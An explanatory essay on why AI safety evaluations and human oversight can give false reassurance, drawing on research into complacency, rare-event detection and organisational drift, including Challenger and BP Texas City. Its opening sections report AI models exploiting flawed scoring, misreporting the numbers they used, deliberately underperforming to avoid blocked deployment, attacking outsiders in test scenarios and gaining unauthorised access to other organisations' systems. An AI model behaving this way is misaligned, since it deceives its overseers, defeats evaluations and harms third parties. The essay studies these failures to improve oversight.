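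peralice nearly drew a similar conclusion about Fable 5.2. The model hardly ever cheated in most of the honeypots in a new benchmark, and its average across all of them was about 10%, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. That looked like a solution to straightforward cheating. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have real flaws, it exploited them. peralice's provisional view is that the model lies, exaggerates and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, and that the big improvement is limited to a recognisable kind of trap. One ordinary task is thin support for that, though it is the kind of check that a honeypot score needs.

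What a model says can likewise differ from what it does. A test that only asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer would be wrong would have given reassuring answers once the model had a few clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to check. Most of the other models in the replay also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person.

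### Tests that no longer separate models

A test is *saturated* when so many models get the best possible result that it can no longer show which is safer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in the 100 scenarios. By the rule of three, their true rates in such scenarios could still be as high as 0.6% and 1% respectively, and possibly higher because repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. More importantly, the models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if those obstacles disappeared.

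The rates for OpenAI's models fit that worry. They rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra as the models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues think falling practical barriers might partly explain the rise, although GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to compare because the model believed its results were fabricated.

Evaluators can learn more from a saturated test by recording how far a model goes. The institute tracked five stages, from looking into an outsider to delivering malicious code. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks but never delivered one, while Opus 5.5 did not get that far. A table showing only the final stage would have hidden this difference.

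A low result can also come from *under-elicitation*, when testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. In 153 of 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it reached the limit on how much text it could process before it had used all its allotted turns. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%, a much bigger drop than other models showed. Järviniemi and colleagues think that longer runs might have produced more attacks, so its 8% may be too low. A company that treated that figure as a safe upper limit could therefore underestimate the risk.

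The institute also reduced this problem by switching off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests and setting the models to reason at high effort. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks testers to explain how they checked for anything that could invalidate a result. Its examples include refusals that hide the behaviour under study and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without showing the ability being tested. Refusals matter particularly in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that declines to help with a cyberattack may look incapable of helping, while someone who gets past the refusal could still obtain that help. Models may also hold back on purpose, as o3 sometimes did when a high score would have blocked its deployment.

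### Harm that nobody looks for or reports

Even a good test covers only the uses that a company thinks to measure, and companies use their own models heavily in research, testing and training. After finding that Claude could have had internet access during some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed another set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, while gathering material for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident there, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

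Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic had not missed many similar incidents, though it relied on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by others. Before the searches, few incidents were known, mostly because there had been little effort to find them. Anthropic also concluded, in an analysis that Järviniemi and colleagues cite, that a monitor checking transcripts after the fact would probably not have flagged one of the incidents.

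Users, like the retailer's customers, don't report errors they fail to notice, and a model's account of its own work can make errors harder to spot. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them, found the model's explanations convincing and blamed bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers the model claimed to use were different from the ones in its code. A customer without a grader would probably have missed the discrepancy.

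Companies find it even harder to hear from people who aren't their customers. Someone whose project receives malicious code from a fake account may not know that an AI agent sent it, let alone which company to contact. If companies give agents more work that affects outsiders, customer complaints will probably cover a shrinking share of the harm.

### When other evidence confirms an improvement

A falling failure rate can still reflect a real improvement in safety, and data from actual use sometimes supports this. After incidents with a new model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and turned the observed failures into tests. The company found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. Such tests have the advantage of resembling situations that actually occurred. But OpenAI also improved the model's training and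 monitoring at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed to the safer behaviour.

Hsu and Arnesen give another reason not to assume that tests always understate the danger. Their six models behaved better in real use than in the tests, so a company that relied on the tests alone would have overestimated how often its agents made unsafe decisions. Loosening a safeguard on that evidence might be justified, provided the production data covered the situations the safeguard was for.

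Interpretability could in principle provide similar confirmation by showing that a model avoids harm for reasons that do not depend on being tested. The work on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 instead raised doubt, because it linked some of the models' choices to their recognition of a test. If researchers suppressed Opus 5.5's awareness of being tested and still found almost no attacks, that would be much better evidence of safety than the model's current score.

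For now, the best confirmation of a test result usually comes from data on real use, which outsiders can rarely access. OpenAI says this evidence is less vulnerable to models changing their behaviour under test, but acknowledges that labs usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers. OpenAI uses recent conversations to simulate a new model's deployment and predict how often it will misbehave. An outside tester who gets a result like Opus 5.5's zero usually cannot compare it with how the model has behaved with customers.

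## How people judge risk after a long run without harm

The person who interprets a company's safety indicators has usually seen very little go wrong. In most controlled experiments on this situation, psychologists found that people relax more than the evidence justifies, but in one well-known set of experiments people grew stricter as problems became rarer.

### Near misses that feel like successes

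Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower only after a failure.

A second set of experiments tested what people do after a near miss. Participants planned a vehicle's daily operations in a computer exercise and could look up estimates of wheel damage. The supplement to Dillon and Tinsley shows that both groups received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. This group felt less at risk and was more likely to choose the riskier option.

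Some relaxation after a near miss can be rational. Suppose an operator thinks a hazard is equally likely to have a 10% or a 40% chance of causing disaster each time it occurs. Surviving it three times should raise the operator's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 77%. Dillon and Tinsley considered such updating, but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of how likely failure was. A company could therefore keep the same probability in its risk register while the people who use it become bolder.

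Expertise does not seem to protect people from the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a follow-up study in which members of the public and professional risk experts decided how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than the others, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

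*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Suppose the retailer's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, but the message bounces because the stranger mistyped their own email address. An incident report could accurately state that nobody received the data, or that only a typing error kept the stranger from receiving it. Managers who read the second version would probably be more careful.

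These experiments relied mostly on hypothetical scenarios, and real behaviour may differ. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina, where people evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, this false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate.

### Learning about rare events from experience

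People can at least interpret a near miss, but more often they have never seen the rare event. Parents who read about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough may learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, while few doctors have seen this happen to a patient. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to suggest that doctors and parents may disagree partly because they learned about the risk in different ways.

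In an experiment published in 2004, 100 Israeli students made a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one to play for real money.

One of the six choices resembles a decision about whether to pay for a safeguard. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Among students who had read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Across all six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

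Small samples explain much of this. The typical student clicked 15 times before deciding, or about seven times per button, and an event with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven clicks. In the choice about the 32-point loss, 12 students saw the loss less often than its true probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six took the gamble. Recent outcomes also seemed to count for more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's samples correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

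Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost the whole effect. They reanalysed the data using prospect theory, a standard account of choice in which people give small probabilities *extra* weight. Most choices contradicted the theory when analysed with the true probabilities, but fitted it when analysed with the frequencies each student had seen. Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched the frequencies the students had seen, with a typical correlation of 0.97. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued for an effect beyond sampling error.

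The dispute matters for choosing a remedy. If Fox and Hadar are right, supervisors may interpret their experience accurately and still misjudge the risk, because that experience doesn't include the rare event. Suppose an AI agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 replies, and 20 reviewers read 500 replies each. Together they should see about ten such mistakes, but about 12 of the 20 reviewers will see none. Most reviewers could then truthfully tell a manager that they have never seen the agent do anything dangerous. Pooling their records would largely solve this problem. If people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen, pooling would help less.

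The stakes in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment were very low, since a student who lost 32 points lost only 64 cents. People might look harder for evidence when a mistake could injure someone. The researchers also counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare. Supervisors of AI may be looking for failures thousands of times rarer, which even a much larger sample could miss.

### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

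People can also miss a rare problem that is in plain view. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of simulated luggage images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity is only one possible reason for those rates.

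Searchers seem to behave differently when targets become rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes searchers who answer "absent" faster, look at fewer objects in each image and become less willing to report a target. This reluctance reduces both false alarms and correct detections, so a screening team can appear more accurate while missing more targets. Some searchers also get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it before they have finished looking.

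Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers watching for road hazards. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. The effect would probably be larger when a target is hard to distinguish from its surroundings.

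Reviewing an AI agent's transcripts resembles medical screening. In older research on vigilance, observers watched for a brief signal and could miss it by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist can study an image for as long as necessary. The radiologist therefore decides when to stop, and because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, stopping early is nearly always harmless. A transcript also stays on the screen, and a reviewer who skims it will usually be right to approve it.

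### When rarity makes people stricter

Levari and colleagues (2018) found an effect in the opposite direction, with people widening their idea of a problem as clear examples became rarer. They asked people to pick out blue dots from a mixture of blue and purple ones. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple dots blue. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

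When targets become rare, people may miss more of them or widen their definition of a target. Both effects are reliable, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, and which one occurs can depend on whether people get feedback after each judgement. Searchers who are told the right answer every time soon learn that "nothing there" is nearly always correct. Without feedback, people have to judge each item against the others, so a mildly suspicious one stands out more once the worst are gone. People are therefore more likely to miss targets that are clearly defined but hard to spot when they regularly learn whether they were right. They are more likely to widen the definition when the category is vague and nobody corrects their judgements.

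Reviewers at work often hear quickly from a colleague when they flag a harmless reply, but they may never find out when they approve a harmful one. That would tend to make them more reluctant to flag replies. The retailer's reviewers could show both effects at once, overlooking the rare reply that reveals an address while objecting to a slightly brusque tone that they would have ignored a year earlier.

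The number of flagged replies can plateau even as the agent improves, if reviewers widen their definition and flag milder replies as the worst ones become rarer. The company might then keep a safeguard that it no longer needs. To check for this, it could give reviewers some replies from the previous year, with the original labels removed, and see whether they flag more of them than reviewers did then.

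### How people supervise AI agents

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve fewer of its actions one by one than new users do, but they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Both findings come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's copy of Anthropic's text.

The agent is also working for longer without stopping. In the longest-running sessions, its uninterrupted working time nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to a summary of the findings in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models are not the only cause. Growing trust and more ambitious tasks may also have contributed.

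These users may well have found a better way to supervise. Step-by-step approval may achieve less than it seems to because, as Gomes and McPeak of the coding company Cursor argue, people who see enough permission requests stop reading them carefully. Cursor has an interest in this argument, since it sells a feature that reduces such requests, but the argument fits the experiments on rare targets. Approving can become a habit after hundreds of harmless actions in a row, whereas a person who interrupts an agent has usually noticed something.

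But more interruptions do not rule out complacency. Users cannot interrupt over problems they miss, and they may sometimes interrupt to correct the agent's style or because they have changed their minds. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction. People who stay for hundreds of sessions probably trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up, so the comparison may partly reflect who stays. The increase is also fairly small, and The Decoder wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

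To distinguish the two explanations, Anthropic would need to know what share of the agent's serious errors users catch at each level of experience. If experienced users catch at least as large a share as new users do, the change in method has not reduced safety. It would also help to know whether experienced users interrupt mostly before risky actions, such as deleting files, or at roughly random points.

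### Confidence from knowledge and confidence from silence

*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) helps to explain how the same growing confidence can have a good or a bad basis. Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 19 undocumented North Korean defectors in north-east China about how they use phones and avoid surveillance. Chinese authorities can detain defectors and send them back to North Korea, so a mistake could be disastrous. Nearly all of the nine interviewees who had lived in China for at least three years had become less cautious over time.

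Two of the nine showed what Meng and colleagues call adaptive habituation. They had learned about digital security, for example through training from a charity, and had replaced general avoidance with precautions against specific dangers. Six showed erosive habituation. They relaxed because nothing bad had happened, and they understood no better how surveillance works. One of them said, "I just got less scared as time went on."

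One of the defectors had sent many photos while living in the same place for two years before a friend pointed out that a photo contained the location where it was taken. Two years without trouble were poor evidence that sending them was safe, because someone could still use the photos later.

The study is small, and only two people represent the adaptive path, so it cannot show how common either path is, even among defectors. The interviewees described past changes from memory, and Meng and colleagues did not follow them over time or check the surveillance incidents they reported. Still, the distinction between the paths suggests asking anyone who has become more relaxed about an AI agent what they have learned that makes them less worried. One programmer might answer that the agent handles tests well but sometimes deletes configuration files, so they watch its deletions closely. Another,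 with the same approval rate in Anthropic's data, might only be able to say that nothing has gone wrong so far.

### Why a nearly reliable system is hard to supervise

The better a system becomes, the less practice its supervisor gets at catching failures. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* illustrates the problem with three self-driving cars. The first is correct 99% of the time, and its driver stays alert because he has to take over every day. The second is always correct, so its driver can safely relax. The third is correct 99.99% of the time and needs its driver about once in 100 days. Monitoring it feels pointless, so the driver's attention and skills decline, and the car crashes after a couple of months.

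This is a thought experiment with no data behind it, but simple arithmetic shows when it would hold:

harm rate = failure rate × share of failures the supervisor misses

If the driver of the 99% car misses one in 1,000 of its failures, harm follows 0.001% of the car's decisions. If the driver of the 99.99% car misses half of its failures, harm follows 0.005% of decisions, so the more reliable car is five times as dangerous.

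The result depends on the first driver being extremely attentive. The better car fails a hundredth as often, so it does more harm only if its driver misses more than 100 times as large a share of failures. A driver who missed over 1% of the first car's failures would be safer in the second car even if they missed every failure there. The prevalence effect is much too small to offset a hundredfold drop in failures. In Wolfe and colleagues' luggage task, targets became 50 times rarer while the share people missed rose only four-fold, so missed targets per 1,000 images fell by about 92%.

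The valley is therefore most plausible where supervisors catch nearly every error at first, as drivers do with a car that often needs correcting. People who review an agent's code or emails probably miss well over 1% of its errors from the beginning. A large improvement in the agent's reliability should then usually reduce the harm per task, even if reviewers become less careful. Total harm can still grow if the company responds by giving the agent far more work, or work in which each failure does more damage.

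## How organisations lower their own standards

A supervisor who catches every breach of a rule gives little protection if the organisation has already weakened the rule. Three accounts of how this happens are particularly influential. The sociologist Diane Vaughan focuses on what people come to believe, the safety scientist Jens Rasmussen on the pressures they work under, and the engineers Karen Marais, Joseph Saleh and Nancy Leveson on what happens to an organisation's goals and oversight.

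### Beliefs, pressures and goals

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a 1996 study of the *Challenger* disaster, and Barkett and colleagues apply it to AI companies. Once people accept a departure, such as a shortcut or damage that the design does not allow for, they judge the next one against this new normal instead of the original rule. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, add that people inside an organisation can stop noticing a hazard that would alarm an outsider.

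Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as movement inside a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff cannot cope with the workload, and beyond the third an accident can happen. Managers push for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the third edge. The way people work also varies from day to day, and near that edge an ordinary variation can cause an accident.

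People usually know when they are over budget or overworked, but the limit of safe operation is much harder to see. Hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so when one layer fails there may be no visible effect. How far one person can safely go also depends on whether other people have kept their own layers working. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about extra equipment, excess passengers and cargo, timetables and crew working patterns. Together these decisions made the ship less stable and its docking procedure unsafe, but the people making them were unlikely to see how they combined. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a simulation and reproduced the drift towards unsafe operation, so the pressures he described could be enough to cause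 it.

Marais and Leveson describe a pattern they call eroding safety, in which an organisation falls short of its safety goal. It can close the gap by improving safety, which is expensive and slow to show results, or by lowering the goal. Suppose the retailer wants no more than 50 wrong answers a month and finds 100. Improving the agent might take half a year, but managers could raise the limit to 100 in one meeting. Each change makes the next one easier, because people learn that goals are negotiable.

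A goal can also change in practice while its wording stays the same. Marais and Leveson describe schemes that reward workers for reporting the fewest incidents. Workers respond by hiding small accidents and near misses, so the goal shifts from improving safety to reporting less. Marais and Leveson cite a study of the California construction industry that found such a scheme can make work more dangerous.

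Marais and Leveson treat eroding goals and complacency as two forms of the same decline, but complacency begins when good results make oversight look excessive, while goals erode when results are disappointing. Both can occur in different departments of the same organisation. In *Archetypes for organizational safety*, Marais, Saleh and Leveson stress that independent decisions of this kind can combine to harm safety in ways nobody foresaw.

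These accounts lead to different predictions. If a company stopped pressing for lower costs, the drift Rasmussen describes should slow, but people who had come to see a worn part as normal would probably keep accepting it. In an anonymous survey, staff who have normalized a practice should say it is safe, while staff under pressure are more likely to say it is risky but they have no choice. Eroding goals should often leave a series of revised targets or missed deadlines in the company's records.

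### Fifteen small increases

A small model shows how an organisation can reach disaster by steps that each look reasonable. Suppose the owner of a machine limits its load to 1 unit. The machine will fail at 2 units, but nobody knows this. After every period without trouble, the owner raises the limit by 5% and runs the machine at the new limit. After *n* increases the limit is

*L*ₙ = 1.05ⁿ

| Increase | New limit | Distance from failure | Clean periods before the decision |
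|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5th | 1.28 | 0.72 | 5 |
| 10th | 1.63 | 0.37 | 10 |
| 14th | 1.98 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 15th | 2.08 | Past the failure point | 15 |

The owner's record is longest and most reassuring just before the machine fails. Each proposed increase also looks modest, because people compare it with the limit they are used to. The fourteenth increase is 5%, like the others, but it leaves the machine carrying 98% more than the original limit. A $50 refund limit that rose by 5% after every quiet month would pass $100 on the fifteenth increase.

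A clean period at a load of 1.5 proves only that the failure point is higher than 1.5. Suppose the owner initially believes that the failure point is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. The chance that the first increase will cross it is 0.05 divided by 2, or 2.5%. Before the fifteenth increase, the owner has ruled out everything up to 1.98. That increase covers 0.099 of the remaining 1.02, so the chance of crossing the failure point is nearly 10%. The owner should consider it about four times as risky as the first increase, even though someone who only counted clean periods would be much more confident by then.

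The owner could learn far more by loading a spare machine until it broke. If it broke at 2, that would justify raising the limit to perhaps 1.3 and show where to stop. The model is harsher than many real situations because the machine gives no warning before it fails. A real machine might start to creak at 1.7, which would help if people still treated creaking as a reason to stop.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

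NASA had plenty of warning about the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each booster consisted of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, which could make the backup ring useless. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected in writing, and in a 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, and managers did not order a redesign.

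The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened after each flight. The table gives the main steps.

| Flight | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas had damaged primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
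| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings and heated a backup ring | The top-level review accepted the damage because exposure was brief and there was a backup |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in two joints between segments | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |

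In less than four years, the working standard went from allowing no damage, to allowing limited damage to a primary ring, to allowing a primary ring that did not seal at all as long as the backup held. One member of the Commission suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, that the criteria for flying had risen as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the flight on which the primary ring had failed to seal.

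Some of the steps had evidence behind them. The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches was only about 5%, but later tests showed that a ring could still seal with 0.125 inches missing. Taken alone, that revision may have been justified. But the calculated maximum assumed that the primary ring sealed, and on 51-B it had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that this failure should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints. Mulloy replied that a faulty ring had probably passed a weak leak test, and that engineers had since doubled the test pressure.

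The stronger leak test seems to have made damage more common. It blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, which gave hot gas a path to them. As engineers raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with ring problems in those joints rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could contribute to erosion, but wanted to be certain that each joint passed it.

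NASA's formal standard had meanwhile become stricter. In December 1982, Marshall stopped classifying the backup ring as fully reliable and recognised that failure of the primary ring alone could destroy the shuttle. Three months later, less than a week before the next launch, NASA waived the resulting requirement. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection. Managers still relied on the backup ring to justify later flights.

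In the load model the failure point is fixed, but in the shuttle's joints it depended on temperature. Thiokol found in 1985 that at 75°F an O-ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds when the gap widened. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joints were at about 31°F when *Challenger* launched on January 28, 1986, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

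Complacency explains only part of this. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, said people had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". But the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew, and a colleague began an October report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" These warnings did not reach several of the most senior officials. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system before anyone had fixed it. When the Commission asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy said was a mistake. As a result, it did not come up in the flight review as an open constraint.

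NASA repeated part of this pattern before it lost *Columbia* in 2003. Sedlar and colleagues write that insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and that NASA downgraded the problem a few months before a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle's wing. They also cite research by Dillon, Tinsley and others that found reports of anomalies fell over time before both disasters. The researchers think people had probably stopped regarding some events as anomalies, although repairs could account for part of the decline. Normalization can therefore improve a safety indicator, such as an anomaly count, while the hazard remains. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people's idea of a problem widened.

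### Falling injury rates at BP

Managers at BP's Texas City refinery watched an indicator of personal safety, which covers injuries such as falls and cuts. The improvement it showed was real, but it didn't measure process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control and depends on things like valves, alarms and maintenance. An explosion at the refinery on March 23, 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

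The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. Izundu quotes its finding that BP had achieved "significant improvement in personal safety performance" but had not emphasised process safety. Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions At BP's U.S. Refineries* reports that the panel also found serious departures from safe practice and "apparent complacency toward serious process safety risks" at every refinery.

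Managers could easily miss the difference. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of a major explosion. Better boots and handrails halve the injuries, while neglected maintenance raises the chance of an explosion to 5%. The refinery still has a 77% chance of getting through the next five years without an explosion. Its managers would then report half as many injuries and no disasters, even though the annual risk of an explosion had increased fivefold.

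The Texas City evidence fits more than one account. BP had eliminated several thousand American jobs before the explosion, and many experienced engineers had left, which fits the cost pressure that Rasmussen describes. BP also tolerated serious departures from safe practice, which is closer to what Vaughan describes. Managers could also have misread the injury rate even without budget cuts or tolerance of broken rules.

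BP was not the only company to have this problem. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, report that figures for minor injuries and similar events have levelled off in many industries, and that the same industries sometimes have large, unexpected fatal accidents. Injury rates are therefore a poor warning of disaster, though this does not mean that a low rate makes one more likely. The Chemical Safety Board called on BP to adopt new indicators.

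### The trouble with starting from disasters

The panel found serious deficiencies at all five refineries, but only Texas City had suffered the disaster that led to the investigation. If investigators had visited only Texas City, they might have thought its deficiencies set it apart from the other refineries.

Much of the research on drift can't show whether drift causes accidents, because researchers often choose cases that ended badly. Suppose 90 out of every 100 refineries tolerate serious departures from safe practice. Even if those departures had no effect on explosions, investigators would find them after about 90% of explosions. Similarly, Rasmussen pointed out that workers hardly ever follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly what the rules say. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find somebody who broke a rule.

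Researchers who study only disasters leave out organisations whose standards drifted without an accident and those whose standards did not drift. NASA and Thiokol managers made a similar mistake on the night before *Challenger*'s last flight. They compared the temperatures only of flights with heat damage to the O-rings and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three incidents in 20 flights at 66°F or above.

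Research on normalization of deviance does little to fill this gap. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases, found 147 publications and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries. By their classification, 13 are conceptual articles. Roughly another 15 start from accidents, other failures or malpractice claims. Sedlar and colleagues did not score the quality of the studies, because the usual methods do not suit conceptual papers and case studies, and they call their framework preliminary. The review is a useful guide to what researchers think causes drift, but it can't show how often drift leads to harm.

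It also suggests that researchers use one term for several different processes. Growing used to a risk, which is central to Vaughan's account, is a theme in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but in only three of the 14 on healthcare. Pressure to get more done is a theme in 11 of the healthcare papers. A clinician who disconnects a patient's monitor early to free up an operating room may fully understand the risk, so this case is closer to Rasmussen's account.

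Some departures from a rule show that the rule, or the workplace, needs to change. Sedlar and colleagues cite hospital staff who wash their hands less often because the washing stations are inconveniently placed. Moving the stations would probably help more than a stricter warning. Other rules may be so impractical that people could not do their jobs if they followed them. A count of broken rules would not distinguish these problems from a dangerous decline in standards.

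Hindsight can also make warnings look clearer than they were. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew of the risks long before disasters such as Bhopal and *Challenger* but did not act on them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts the Commission's similar conclusion that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". Boisjoly's memo is good evidence for this view because he wrote it six months before the launch. But a shuttle has many critical parts, and investigators had good reason to look for memos about the one that failed. Judging how useful such a warning was at the time would also require knowing how many equally alarming memos concerned parts that never caused an accident.

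The objection applies less to evidence that includes uneventful cases. The research on shuttle anomalies covered successful missions as well as the two disasters, though only at one agency. Yorio and Moore's mining study also included mines where nobody died, but it did not measure whether the mines had lowered their standards.

### Organisations that stay alert

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe argue that some organisations with good safety records do not drift into carelessness during long quiet periods. They drew on research into high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. People in these organisations treat small failures as signs of larger problems, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can make the decision regardless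 of rank.

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is another often-cited example. By 2007 its warships had travelled more than 128 million miles, and a former director credited the programme's safety record to its culture. Such examples suggest that drift is avoidable, but, like the disaster studies, they tend to be selected by outcome, in this case a good safety record. Some less careful organisations may have equally good records because they were lucky, so a clean record does not prove that an organisation was careful.

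In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the conclusions of this research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also criticise it for confusing reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its designers specified every time, but it can still contribute to an accident if the specification is wrong.

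People may also find it harder to stay alert as small failures disappear. Marais and Leveson cite René Amalberti's argument that in systems with less than one accident per 10 million events, people need to notice some errors to remain aware of danger, so removing the last few can make a disaster more likely. This is plausible and fits the evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. But the claim would be very hard to test because accidents in such systems are so infrequent, and an organisation could use it to excuse tolerating errors that it ought to fix.

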